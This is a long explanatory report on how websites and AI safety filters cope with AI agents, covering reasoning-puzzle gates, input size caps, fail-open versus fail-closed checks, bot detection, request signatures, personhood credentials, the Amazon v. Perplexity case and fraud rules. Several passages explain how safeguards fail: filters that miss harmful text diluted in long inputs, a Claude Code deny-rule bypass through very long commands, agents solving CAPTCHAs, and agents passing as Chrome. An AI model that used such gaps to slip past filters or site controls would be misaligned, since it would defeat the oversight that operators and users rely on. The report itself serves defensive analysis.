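- Robustness: attackers can't take a shortcut with a web search, a ready-made solver or cheap human labor, and checking the answers doesn't open new ways to attack the server.
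- Compatibility: the site can adjust the difficulty, and agents that handle only text or run on small models can still take part.

CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles meant to keep bots out, fail on robustness because AI models and paid human solvers can get past them. They also fail on compatibility because an agent that handles only text can't see the pictures. Proof-of-work, which makes the visitor's computer do a set amount of otherwise useless arithmetic, fails on both criteria too. Attackers with graphics chips or networks of hijacked computers can do the arithmetic easily, and some agents can't run the necessary software.

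Existing reasoning problems didn't work either, because ordinary programs can solve logic puzzles, checking a coding answer means running a stranger's code, and writing good science questions takes experts.

The researchers propose a word puzzle instead, in which the first letters of the answers to several clues spell a word. In an easy example, the clues include an ancient epic about Troy and the simplest geometric figure. The answers are *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, which give "isles". Harder puzzles have longer words and more obscure clues. An AI model writes the puzzles in advance, so during a visit the site only compares one word with the stored answer.

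The team measured computation by the number of tokens each model generated. The largest gap was on the hardest puzzles, where OpenAI's o3-mini used about 5,000 tokens to write the puzzles for a session and DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000 to reach correct answers, 9.2 times as many. The average gap was 6.4-fold for models that reason at length before answering and 5.2-fold for those that don't.

The largest gap came from DeepSeek R1, which used the most tokens but solved 37% of a mixed set of puzzles, while OpenAI's o3 solved 61%. A gate like this may therefore burden people with weaker agents the most, even though compatibility was supposed to protect them.

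A gap of six to nine times is also rather small for a defense. A visitor can ask for a puzzle and leave without trying to solve it, spending almost nothing while using up a puzzle the site paid to make. The site could reuse its puzzles, but then attackers could collect the answers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that making the puzzles still costs more than they would like, and they expect large companies to supply puzzles as a service.

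Ten volunteers also tried the gate without AI help. They got through in 2 of 10 attempts without the internet and in 6 of 10 with it, averaging about 11 minutes in both cases. An agent using a web browser got through every time, averaging 2 minutes 35 seconds with o3-mini and 4 minutes 50 seconds with o3. Agents that connected directly to the service, without a browser, took 30 and 17 seconds.

Kumar and colleagues count people's failure to solve the puzzles as a strength, since an attacker couldn't hire cheap workers to solve them. But the gate would also shut out ordinary human visitors. The proposed solution is to let people skip the puzzles by logging in or by using a device that can confirm they are human. Someone who only wanted to read a page would then have to give up anonymity, and attackers would have a good reason to imitate people who can skip the puzzles.

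A 17-second delay is short for an agent, which could pass the gate about 5,000 times a day. In one version of the design, a single pass lasts for the rest of the session, so the site would still need an ordinary rate limit within each session. The main deterrent is the price of the tokens. The reasoning models averaged about 4,400 tokens per puzzle across a mix of difficulties, which would cost about 4 cents at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. A million attempts would cost $44,000, though an attacker using stolen keys wouldn't pay it.

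These models are now well out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models. In the original study, showing a model many solved examples raised its accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and extra training on the puzzles had mixed results. Neither result is a good guide to how a far more capable model would perform. If newer models solve the puzzles with less reasoning, sites will have to make the puzzles harder to require as much reasoning as before, and most people who tried the existing ones without the internet already failed to solve them.

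Legitimate agents also have to do the extra computing. A million legitimate visits at 4,400 tokens each would use 4.4 billion tokens to produce words the site already has. Kumar and colleagues accept that their gate increases energy use for both sides, and suggest that future puzzles might do useful work, though they haven't designed any. A 4-cent fee would deter a scraper about as well as a puzzle that costs 4 cents to solve, and the publisher would keep the money, but the site would need a way to collect very small payments from visitors it can't identify.

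## What should a check do with input longer than a person would write?

A reasoning gate makes the visitor do the heavy computing, but a site that scans incoming text for attacks does the computing itself, and longer text takes more of it. Most scanners therefore have a size cap, past which they stop reading or apply another rule. The cap matters little if almost nobody sends text that long, but agents often do.

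A web application firewall, one common scanner, searches each request to a website for signs of an attack. *Handling large requests with a Web Application Firewall (WAF)* warns that a request can go through dozens of slow pattern searches, so attackers could easily overwhelm a site that scanned requests of any size. Memory is a constraint too. Cloudflare (2025) explains that it holds the body of a request, the part that carries a form or a file, in memory while its firewall examines it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges extra on some services to examine bodies over 16 KB.

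Companies rarely explain how they chose a cap. A common one, 8 KB, is about 1,400 words of English, more than people type into most web forms. VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that a check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, stopped applying some rules to very long commands, on the stated assumption that people do not write them, and that Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

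### Past the cap

A designer has four main choices for input that exceeds the cap.

| What the check does | What the designer assumes | Who suffers if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Examines only the first part | Anything harmful is near the start | The site, which accepts text that nothing has examined |
| Lets everything through | Long input is rare and mostly harmless | The site and its other users |
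| Asks a person | Somebody is available and able to judge | The principal, whose job stops until someone answers |
| Refuses | Legitimate users can send something shorter | Customers with long documents, and their agents |

AWS's firewall offers three of the four options. For sites behind some AWS services, it can examine only the first 8 KB of a request body. For others, including AgentCore Gateway, an AWS product made for agents, the limit is 16 KB by default and can be raised to 64 KB. AWS (2024) increased the default from 8 KB to 16 KB for several services at no extra charge.

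Suppose an agent sends a 40 KB order to a shop with an 8 KB cap, and the shop has a rule that blocks any body containing attack code. The shop can choose one of three settings for oversized requests:

- With "Continue", the firewall examines the first 8 KB. If it finds nothing there and no other rule objects, the shop receives all 40 KB, four-fifths of it unexamined.
- With "No match", the firewall skips this rule without examining even the first 8 KB, and moves on to the next one.
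- With "Match", the firewall treats the order as if it had found attack code, and blocks it.

AWS makes customers choose a setting if they write the rule in its web console. Anywhere else the default is "Continue", so if a company sets up its firewall with a script and doesn't specify how to handle long requests, the firewall will examine only the first part of each one.

"Match" is the strict setting here only because the rule blocks matching requests. If the rule allowed them instead, "Match" would let in every oversized request. AWS suggests blocking oversized requests with a separate rule that runs first, with narrow exceptions for the ones a site needs, though the firewall still can't inspect those requests in full.

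A check that reads only the start of a long input can fail even when nobody is attacking it. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) tested a filter that read only the first 256 tokens of each text. One of its tasks was to decide whether an answer agreed with a source passage, which came first in the input. The cutoff removed the question and answer from over 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and from every longer input, so the filter judged those inputs without the answer it was meant to check.

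### How long is an agent's input?

The best figures on input length come from programmers. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a typical step, the AI model reread about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation and files, received 875 new ones, and wrote 214. Other uses involve much less text. *State of AI* (2026) found that the average request to AI models through one large service had grown from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, mostly because of programming.

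Model Armor, a Google Cloud product, screens what people and agents send to AI models. Its filter for attempts to manipulate the model has a limit of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words. That would be a very long message for a person to type, but it is only about a twelfth of what the model reads in a typical coding step.

A site that refused any step with more than 10,000 tokens of input would stop well over three-quarters of the steps that Zhu and colleagues recorded. If it counted only the new text in each step, it would stop fewer than one in ten. But even rare refusals can interrupt many tasks. The recorded tasks averaged nearly nine steps, and refusing 2% of steps at random would interrupt about one nine-step task in six.

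Agents write much less than they read. In 99% of steps, Claude wrote no more than about 6,600 tokens and Codex no more than about 3,500, which is very roughly 26 KB and 14 KB. Most of what they write would fit under a 64 KB firewall cap, though an agent can also send a large file that it didn't write. Refusing long input would probably disrupt agents less at a website's firewall than at a filter that screens everything they read.

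Limiting input size involves the same tradeoff as setting any other threshold. United Security Providers' *Handling large request and response payloads with OWASP CRS attack detection* calls rejecting oversized requests a significant security improvement, because nothing gets through unexamined, but warns that a cap set too low will block legitimate traffic. Microsoft's firewall has separate settings for how much of a request body it inspects and the size at which it refuses a request. If the refusal size is larger, a request between the two sizes gets through with only its first part examined.

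### Asking a person who isn't there

Claude Code uses the third choice. If it can't fully analyze a command, it asks the user for approval instead of assuming that the command only reads files. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, because its analysis can't handle them. This is a sensible fallback if a developer is at the keyboard and reads the whole command, which may be 1,700 words of code.

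In an unattended run, such as an overnight job that tests and repairs software, nobody sees the prompt. The program has to wait, refuse the command or approve it automatically, so the prompt only postpones the choice between failing open and failing closed. An operator who wants the job finished by morning has a reason to turn prompts off. Claude Code has a mode that skips them, which Anthropic recommends only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

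Waiting for a person can work if the program saves its place. Claude Code Cheat Sheet's *Claude Code Update* (2026) describes an option, added in April 2026, to pause an unattended run at a step that needs human review and resume it later. The delay may be long, however. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the typical wait for the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes and one in a hundred more than 13 hours. Those waits came between tasks, when the developer might have been reading the results or might have gone home, so they are only a rough guide to how long an approval would take.

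### Failing open and failing closed in practice

Products that use the same safety check can differ in whether they block content it fails to scan. Google Cloud's Model Armor skips any file over 4 MB. LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI models, blocks documents too large for Model Armor to scan unless the developer changes a setting to let them through. Google Cloud's own platform for building agents continues without the check when Model Armor is unreachable or has an error. Google acknowledges in *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses.

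A developer can also make a check fail open by accident. If Model Armor finds nothing wrong with a text that exceeds a filter's limit, it reports that it skipped the check rather than that it found no match. A program that blocks only when Model Armor reports a match will treat a skipped check as a clean result.

Cloudflare has had a strong reason to prefer failing open. On December 5, 2025, it began raising its firewall's cap from 128 KB to 1 MB to protect customers from a newly disclosed software flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off. That triggered an old bug that made many websites return errors for about 25 minutes. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare then promised that if a configuration file was faulty, its systems would fall back on a known good state or pass traffic without scoring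 it. It also said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and closed.

By October 2026, Cloudflare's customers could make some of these choices themselves. The company's *WAF Release* (2026) introduced a field that lists which security checks reported a failure on a request. A shop could use it to refuse a login when the check for stolen passwords had failed, while still showing its product pages. Another field marks request bodies that Cloudflare cut short because they exceeded the cap, so a shop could refuse those at the checkout but accept them on pages for uploading documents.

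Failing open is easiest to defend when failures are rare and brief. An outage of a few minutes leaves a few minutes of traffic unchecked, and an attacker usually can't predict when it will happen. A size cap, by contrast, is often public and applies all the time. If most of an agent's input exceeds the cap, a check that fails open leaves most of that input unchecked.

### Raising the cap, splitting the input, or limiting the time

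Raising the cap is the obvious remedy, but it can increase false positives. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) reports that false positives surged after its larger cap took effect, and that the company went back to 128 KB for its largest customers and 8 KB for smaller paying ones. It kept the 1 MB cap for free customers, who weren't seeing more false positives. The surge may have occurred because a longer body contains more text that could match a rule by accident.

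A more efficient parser, the part of a program that works out the structure of its input, allows a higher cap. Suppose two parsers each take a millisecond to read 8 KB. At 1 MB, the one whose time grows in proportion to length takes about an eighth of a second, while the one whose time grows with the square of the length takes about 16 seconds. Replacing the slower parser with the faster one would remove much of the need for a cap and save time for people and agents. A program can also save memory by examining text as it arrives instead of storing the whole input first. Model Armor has no token limit when it screens text this way in real time.

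A check that efficiently reads all of a long input can still miss the harmful part. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 setups of AI filters. On average, the filters caught 73% of the harmful passages when the whole input was about 250 words long, but only 23% when it was about 32,000 words. At that longer length, the best filter still caught 69%, while two caught essentially none.

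The researchers concluded that harmless text diluting the harmful part, more than length itself, weakened the filters. When they filled the long input with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia text, the filters' performance fell much less. A longer input therefore gets a weaker check even if it is well under the cap.

An operator can deal with both the cap and the dilution by splitting a long text into pieces, checking each one separately, and flagging the whole text if any piece looks harmful. Meta recommends this for its filter, which reads only 512 tokens at a time. Chen and colleagues tried it with six filters, adjusting the size of the pieces to the length of the input. Scores on five tests rose by 22 points on average, though filters that already handled long text well gained little. Another method adjusts how the filter's model distributes its attention, without splitting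 the text. It needs less computation and raised scores by 13 points.

False positives add up when a filter checks a long text in pieces. A text of 32,000 words makes about 64 pieces of 512 words each, so a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces will flag 47% of harmless texts that long, if the errors are independent. To keep the rate for whole texts at 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one piece in 6,400. The scores Chen and colleagues reported account for false positives, but more than half of the inputs in their main test were harmful. Precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where harmful input is rare.

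A harmful passage can also fall across the boundary between two pieces. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter that reduces this risk by overlapping the pieces. With pieces of 4,096 tokens that overlap by half, it needs about four passes to read 10,000 tokens. The 119,000 tokens in a typical coding step would take 58 passes. But most of that text is unchanged from the step before, so a check could save its earlier results and read only the new part, plus a little of the old for context. The 875 new tokens in a typical step would usually fit in a single pass. This approach would still miss harm that only becomes apparent from comparing distant parts of a conversation.

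With a time budget, the check spends up to, say, 50 milliseconds on each input, whatever its length. This limits computing time directly, and a long but simple document can get through where a size cap would have stopped it. But the check might pass a document at night and run out of time on the same document at noon, when the servers are busy, which would make failures hard for an agent's owner to understand. An attacker could also send input designed to be slow to check. When time runs out, the operator still has to choose between failing open and failing closed, so a time budget works better to back up the other methods than to replace them.

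The HaloGuard paper also suggests a full scan that runs in the background while the request goes ahead. It can find harm that a quick first check missed, but the agent may have acted by then. A shop could reasonably use a background scan for product reviews, which it can take down later, and make the agent wait for a full scan before a large refund.

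## Can websites still tell people, helpful agents and attackers apart?

A shop that wants agents to wait for a full scan before a large refund has to know which visitors are agents. Telling people from programs is no longer enough, because sites must also tell agents that work for people from attackers, who may use agents too.

### What a site can see

A site can't see its visitor, only the requests that arrive and whatever a script on the page manages to measure. Bot detection relies on four main kinds of evidence:

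- Puzzles: a CAPTCHA asks the visitor to do something that is meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the photos that contain a bus.
- Fingerprints: a browser sends its name and version in a line of text, the user-agent string. A script can also read details such as the screen size and graphics hardware, and the way the browser sets up an encrypted connection gives a further clue. A visitor that claims to be Chrome but connects like a homemade script is probably lying.
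- Behavior: people move a mouse in uneven curves, type at an irregular pace and wander between pages. A simple script fills in a form instantly and goes straight to the next page.
- Reputation: the site, or its security supplier, may have seen the same network address, device or account before. An address in a data center used to be suspicious in itself, since few people shop from one.

A detector usually combines these signals into a score, and the site picks a threshold. Google's reCAPTCHA, for example, has been able to work without showing a puzzle since 2018. It gives each visit a score from 0 to 1, where a low score means a likely bot, and Google suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold.

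Any of these signals can lose precision, as a rate limit does, once customers' agents trigger it. For example, a data-center address is much weaker evidence of an attack when many customers use agents that run in the cloud.

Cequence (2026), a company that sells bot detection, described agents that leave even less to measure. They send requests directly, without a browser, so a script that records mouse movements can't run. The requests often come from ordinary home internet addresses and use valid passwords. Many personal agents do operate a real browser, on the user's computer or the operator's servers, so Cequence's general claim that AI agents "do not run browsers" was too broad. The script runs normally in those browsers, but it may record the mouse jumping to the exact center of a button after a pause of several seconds while the AI model works out what is on the screen.

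An agent's developer could add random variation to its mouse movements and pauses to its typing, but attackers use the same techniques. They also forge browser fingerprints. In June 2026, Arkose Labs, another seller of bot detection, reported that 74% of hostile sessions had false browser details and 69% were falsely presented as running on a Mac.

### How CAPTCHAs stopped working

In the late 1990s, sites began using distorted text to block automated sign-ups. In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who gave CAPTCHAs their name, argued that such a test would either give sites a working defense or, if a program passed it, show that somebody had solved a hard problem in AI. The same year, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that read one kind of puzzle, then in use at Yahoo, 92% of the time.

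Designers responded by making the letters harder for both programs and people to read. By 2014, Google's own software could read the most difficult distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, and the company switched to a checkbox, followed by photo puzzles for visitors it was unsure about. In 2024, Andreas Plesner and colleagues used software to solve 100% of those photo puzzles in their tests, compared with about 70% in earlier attempts.

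By 2023, software could solve distorted-text CAPTCHAs faster and more accurately than people, so a site that lets in whoever passes such a test favors software. In a study that year, Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve several kinds of CAPTCHAs. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and got between 50% and 84% right, while the best published programs took less than a second and were almost always right.

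Attackers could pay people to solve the puzzles, so they didn't need better AI. In 2010, Marti Motoyama and colleagues found that this cost around a dollar per thousand puzzles. At that price, solving a puzzle for each of 400,000 login attempts would cost about $400.

General-purpose agents caught up later than the specialized programs. In Open CaptchaWorld, a test published in May 2025, the best agent solved 40% of a varied set of puzzles and people solved 93%. That November, Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, tried three agents on Google's photo puzzles. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials and the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56%. The one on GPT-5 succeeded in 28%, partly because it reasoned for so long that puzzles expired. All these models are now several generations old, so current agents presumably do much better.

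Whether an agent solves a CAPTCHA also depends on whether its developer wants it to. OpenAI designed Operator, its web agent of early 2025, to hand CAPTCHAs back to the user. An attacker's agent need not do this, so CAPTCHAs may interrupt legitimate agents while letting malicious ones through. Reasoning gates are designed to let software through but aim to make each visit expensive. The site still can't tell whose software is visiting.

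### What agents looked like in late 2026

In November 2026, Arkose and Cequence each published figures from real websites. Both firms benefit if older defenses look inadequate, and each decided for itself which sessions were legitimate, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers traffic from July to September at banking, gaming, technology and travel sites. Just over 65% of Arkose's customers had seen AI agents on login, registration, checkout or similar pages. Sessions from Muse, Meta's agent, rose more than 30-fold in September. Arkose classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots.

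Going by those two percentages, a site that blocked all known bots would lose about one legitimate session for every twelve others. If it blocked all AI agents, it would lose more than three legitimate sessions for each of the rest, some of which may merely have been hard to classify.

Arkose found no verified identity in 97.7% of the legitimate agents' sessions, and Muse appeared as an ordinary Chrome browser. Another personal agent, Instinct, used techniques that Arkose associates with attackers, and 96.8% of its sessions looked medium or high risk. Arkose linked no Instinct or Muse sessions to an attack. That doesn't prove they were all harmless, but a bank that blocked everything at medium risk or above would have turned away nearly every Instinct session without stopping any attack that Arkose knew of.

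Cequence also found the opposite kind of disguise, with attackers posing as a trusted agent. The 414,210 visits under a false agent name, mentioned earlier, reached one marketplace in a single week of October. According to Pogorelec, real agents made only about two-thirds as many visits that week in the five industries Cequence tracked. Beyond using the name, the attackers made little effort to behave like the agent, since every false visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error.

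The genuine agent was much harder to spot. The day after a large consumer company launched a personal agent in September, new traffic appeared at a big telecom carrier. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, looked at bills, checked trade-in offers and put phones in the shopping cart, while appearing to be a normal desktop browser.

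A routine browser update exposed the agent traffic. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, whereas this traffic went from almost none to about 98% on the new version in 48 hours. Thousands of separate people wouldn't update that quickly together, as a company managing its own fleet of browsers would. The carrier let the traffic continue and monitored it. The update pattern was good evidence, but finding it required comparing thousands of sessions over several days, so it couldn't have identified the first visitor on arrival. The agent's operator could also remove the pattern by spreading out its updates.

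Cequence analyzed behavior to block 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts at a global consumer brand in 31 days. About 82% of them, or roughly 2.9 million, scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection.

A site can move its risk threshold to block fewer customers while letting in more attackers, or the reverse, but only if attackers generally score as riskier than customers. In these cases, most of a harmless agent's sessions looked risky and most of an attack's traffic looked safe. The figures come from different products on different sites, so they can't be combined into an error rate for any one detector. But a site that received both kinds of visitor and scored them this way could not separate them with any threshold.

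A third detection vendor makes a similar argument based on volume. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reports that the rates of harmless and malicious automation across all the interactions it analyzed differ by only half of one percent. This comparison is less informative than it first appears, because its meaning depends on the rates themselves. If both are about 10%, a rule that blocks all automation would be wrong about half the time. If they are 0.5% and 1%, one kind is twice as common as the other.

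Companies seem more confident than these findings justify. In the PYMNTS survey of 350 managers responsible for risk, fraud and similar work, only about one in ten said bot traffic caused no difficulty. Yet more than nine in ten large firms were confident they could tell harmful bots from helpful ones, even though large firms reported larger losses than smaller firms did. PYMNTS produced the survey with Trulioo, which sells identity verification.

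### How an agent can sign its requests

Anyone can copy a well-known agent's name into a user-agent string. A digital signature is much harder to fake. HTTP message signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, let software sign chosen parts of a web request. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted a way to use them for bots and agents in 2025, under the name Web Bot Auth, and OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent the same year. It works like this:

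1. The company that operates the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which can only check them, at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page from a shop, the operator's software puts together a short text. It contains the shop's web address, the time, an expiry time and a label for the key.
3. The software signs this text with the private key. It attaches the signature to the request, along with a note of where to find the public key.
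4. The shop fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and rebuilds the same text from the request it received. If anyone has changed a signed part, the signature won't match.
5. The shop checks that the signature hasn't expired. If the text also includes a number for one-time use, the shop makes sure it hasn't seen that number before.

If everything matches, somebody with the operator's private key must have signed this request to this shop a short time ago. An attacker who captures the signature can't use it next week or at another shop, where the web address would be wrong.

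The agent's operator signs the request, so the signature doesn't identify the person directing the agent. A shop could be certain that a request came from OpenAI's agent without knowing whether it was directed by a customer or by a thief with the customer's password. An operator may also use one key for all its users. A rate limit per key would then apply to the combined requests of thousands of strangers, and one abusive user could get the rest blocked.

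A dishonest operator can also have a valid signature, since anyone with a website can create a pair of keys in a minute. Somebody still has to decide which operators to trust. If each site keeps its own list of trusted operators, small developers may never get onto enough lists for their agents to be useful. If a few big security companies keep the lists, they gain a lot of control over which agents can use the web.

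A signature also covers only the parts of the request that the operator included. If it leaves out the body, which might contain the order, the shop can't use the signature to show that nobody altered the order in transit. Even a signature over the whole request wouldn't show that the customer wanted to buy what the agent ordered, which is a matter for payment authorization.

If an agent runs on the user's own computer and its private key is stored there, the user can copy the key and sign whatever they like. The operator can instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request from there, but it would then learn which sites its users visit.

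For now, a site can infer almost nothing about an agent's intent from a missing signature. If 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions have no verified identity, and we assume that no attacker's session has one, then an attacker's session is only about 1.02 times as likely to be unidentified as a legitimate agent's. A site can reasonably treat signed agents better, but it has little basis for treating unsigned ones as hostile.

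### Proving that a person is involved

A personhood credential lets someone prove they are a real person without revealing who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in 2024. In their proposal, an issuer must give each person at most one credential, and the credential must not let anyone, including the issuer, track that person from site to site.

To get a credential, someone proves to the issuer that they are a person who doesn't already have one, perhaps with a passport or a scan of the face or eyes. The person's phone then holds a secret number that the issuer has certified. When the person joins a site, the phone calculates

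pseudonym = *H*(secret, site's name)

where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces the site that a valid credential lies behind the pseudonym without revealing which one. The pseudonym is the same every time the person visits that site, so the site can refuse a second account. At any other site the same person has an unrelated pseudonym.

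This would make it harder to create many accounts, since someone who wants 1,000 would need the credentials of 1,000 people instead of 1,000 email addresses. Attackers could still rent credentials. At an illustrative $20 each, 1,000 credentials would cost $20,000, which is far more than the same number of email accounts but may be worth paying for a profitable fraud.

A credential doesn't show whether a person is at the keyboard, because its owner can give it to an agent. Adler and colleagues regard this as one of its uses, since a site could then accept an agent that has a real person behind it. The site could apply one limit to the person and all their agents together, without working out which of them is clicking.

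The loss of privacy begins with enrollment. To check that each person is real and hasn't enrolled before, the issuer has to collect documents or biometric data from nearly everyone who wants to use the web normally. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises for this purpose. People who lack identity documents or don't trust the issuer would be able to use fewer sites. And once credentials are easy to request, sites that now let anyone read anonymously might start to require them.

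A strict rule of one account per person has drawbacks even if the credential used to enforce it is perfectly private. People sometimes have good reasons for two accounts on one site, such as keeping a medical question apart from their professional life, and someone a site bans by mistake couldn't start again under another name. Privacy also makes enforcement harder, because an issuer that can't trace how its credentials are used can't notice that one attacker is using 1,000 of them.

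Verifying the device is less intrusive than scanning an iris. Since 2022, Apple's phones and computers have been able to give sites a token confirming that a request comes from a genuine device, without identifying it. But someone with a rack of phones can collect tokens too, and an agent on somebody's own phone could presumably use them as easily as the phone's owner.

### Should a site simply block agents?

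Amazon has gone furthest in arguing that it should be able to tell people, helpful agents and attackers apart. Its main opponent in court is Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer. The agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. The dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that an agent was active, which would have let Amazon block it, according to Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Amazon claims that Comet misrepresented itself as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. The two companies also disagree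 about whether Perplexity changed the string on purpose after Amazon briefly blocked the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended that order and then canceled it on August 4. Judge Smith wrote for the court that the hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and that in this case the user did so, using the agent as a tool. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never accessed Amazon's.

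The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's expert had described security risks from the agent, but only one of his examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals merely for using the agent.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concluded that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". That goes further than the opinion, which Smith limited to the facts of the case and one element of the hacking laws. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways and noted that Amazon can still set rules for its users through its terms of service.

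Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), calling the agent "uniquely reckless." The court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

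By then Amazon had also begun to block Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the agent's shopping feature, and that Muse users began seeing a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's terms. Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026). Muse doesn't identify itself, which made it harder to block, so Amazon must have recognized it in some other way.

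Amazon's best argument is that a business should have some say over who resells or operates its service. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should act openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A retailer also has to deal with wrong orders and returns. Amazon says Muse seems to capture and store customers' passwords, but Meta says Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it.

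Some of Amazon's other objections have little to do with safety. It complained to reporters that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages, which matter to its sales, and it launched its own agents in 2025. Customers may want an agent because it ignores what a shop promotes. Blocking all agents is easier to defend on pages where few customers need one and attacks are common. Arkose identified 70.5% of registration sessions as attempts to open fake accounts, so a site could reasonably require people to sign up themselves and allow agents afterwards.

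### Names or conduct?

A site could instead admit agents that identify themselves and turn away the rest. An operator that signs its requests has a reputation to protect. If one of its agents misbehaves, the site can complain to the operator, allow it fewer requests or block it, none of which works on an anonymous visitor. Amazon's public statements come close to this position. It asks agents to identify themselves, but it also wants the right to refuse those that do.

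The immediate objection is that very few agents would get in. Of every 1,000 agent sessions in Arkose's data, about 774 were legitimate, and only about 18 of those carried a verified identity. The share would probably rise if agents got better service by identifying themselves, but an agent that expects to be blocked or limited more strictly for doing so has good reason to keep presenting itself as Chrome.

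Cequence and Arkose both recommend judging visitors by what they do rather than who they claim to be. At the marketplace, a rule against sessions that visit only the sign-in page and fail every attempt would have stopped the false agent without identifying who sent it. The rule would not affect Muse and Instinct users. Most agent traffic needs little attention. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits that Cequence studied in October, 85% only read pages or compared products, while about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. According to Pogorelec, Cequence advises saving extra checks and tight limits for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account.

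This approach fits the field data best of the three, but those examples were easy because an attack with hundreds of thousands of failed logins has a pattern to find. An attacker who already has the right password may sign in once, look at a few products and place an order, just as a customer's agent would. Someone with 1,000 accounts can make every session look ordinary, so the site will detect the pattern only if it compares sessions. Judging conduct also requires the site to record what every visitor does in some detail, which reduces privacy, and to let each session run for a while before judging it.

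Signatures help most in those cases. If a customer always shops through one operator's signed agent, an unsigned visitor with the same password is worth checking, even if it behaves perfectly. The site can ask for a step-up check, an extra proof such as touching a security key. The agent at the telecom carrier got through multi-factor authentication, presumably with its users' help, so passing such a check suggests that the account's owner is involved but doesn't show that the visitor is human. The owner's involvement may be all the carrier needs to know before it ships a phone.

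## What happens to fraud rules when software does the paying?

Before the carrier ships a phone, the payment goes through separate checks at the customer's bank and the shop's payment company. Most of these checks look for behavior that would be odd in a person. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported that two speakers at a banking conference in June warned that banks hadn't built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

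### What the rules expect of a buyer

A velocity check flags too many transactions in a short time. Thieves with a stolen card number want to spend before the owner notices, whereas ordinary shoppers need a few minutes to choose each item. If a bank flags the fourth card payment within ten minutes, an agent shopping for a dinner party could pay a grocer, a wine shop, a bakery and a florist in 20 seconds and have the florist payment flagged. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, points out that an agent can legitimately produce in seconds the pattern that banks associate with a compromised account.

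Velocity is one of several signals that depend on a human buyer.

| What looks suspicious | What the rule assumes | Does an honest agent trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Several payments within minutes | Choosing takes time | Yes, if it buys from several shops or pays for each use of a service |
| An unusual amount | Spending habits change slowly | Seldom, if the customer sets the budget |
| A distant location | Buyers are usually near home | Yes, if it runs in a data center |
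| A new device | People keep the same phone for years | Yes, at least the first time |
| A purchase at 4 a.m. | Buyers sleep | Yes, if it is waiting for a price to drop |
| An instant checkout | People read the page and hesitate | Yes, if it fills in the form all at once |

Some banks also treat hesitation as a warning sign, because people being coached by a scammer over the phone tend to pause and go back while making a transfer. An agent fooled by a scammer pays as quickly as usual, so the bank loses that clue.

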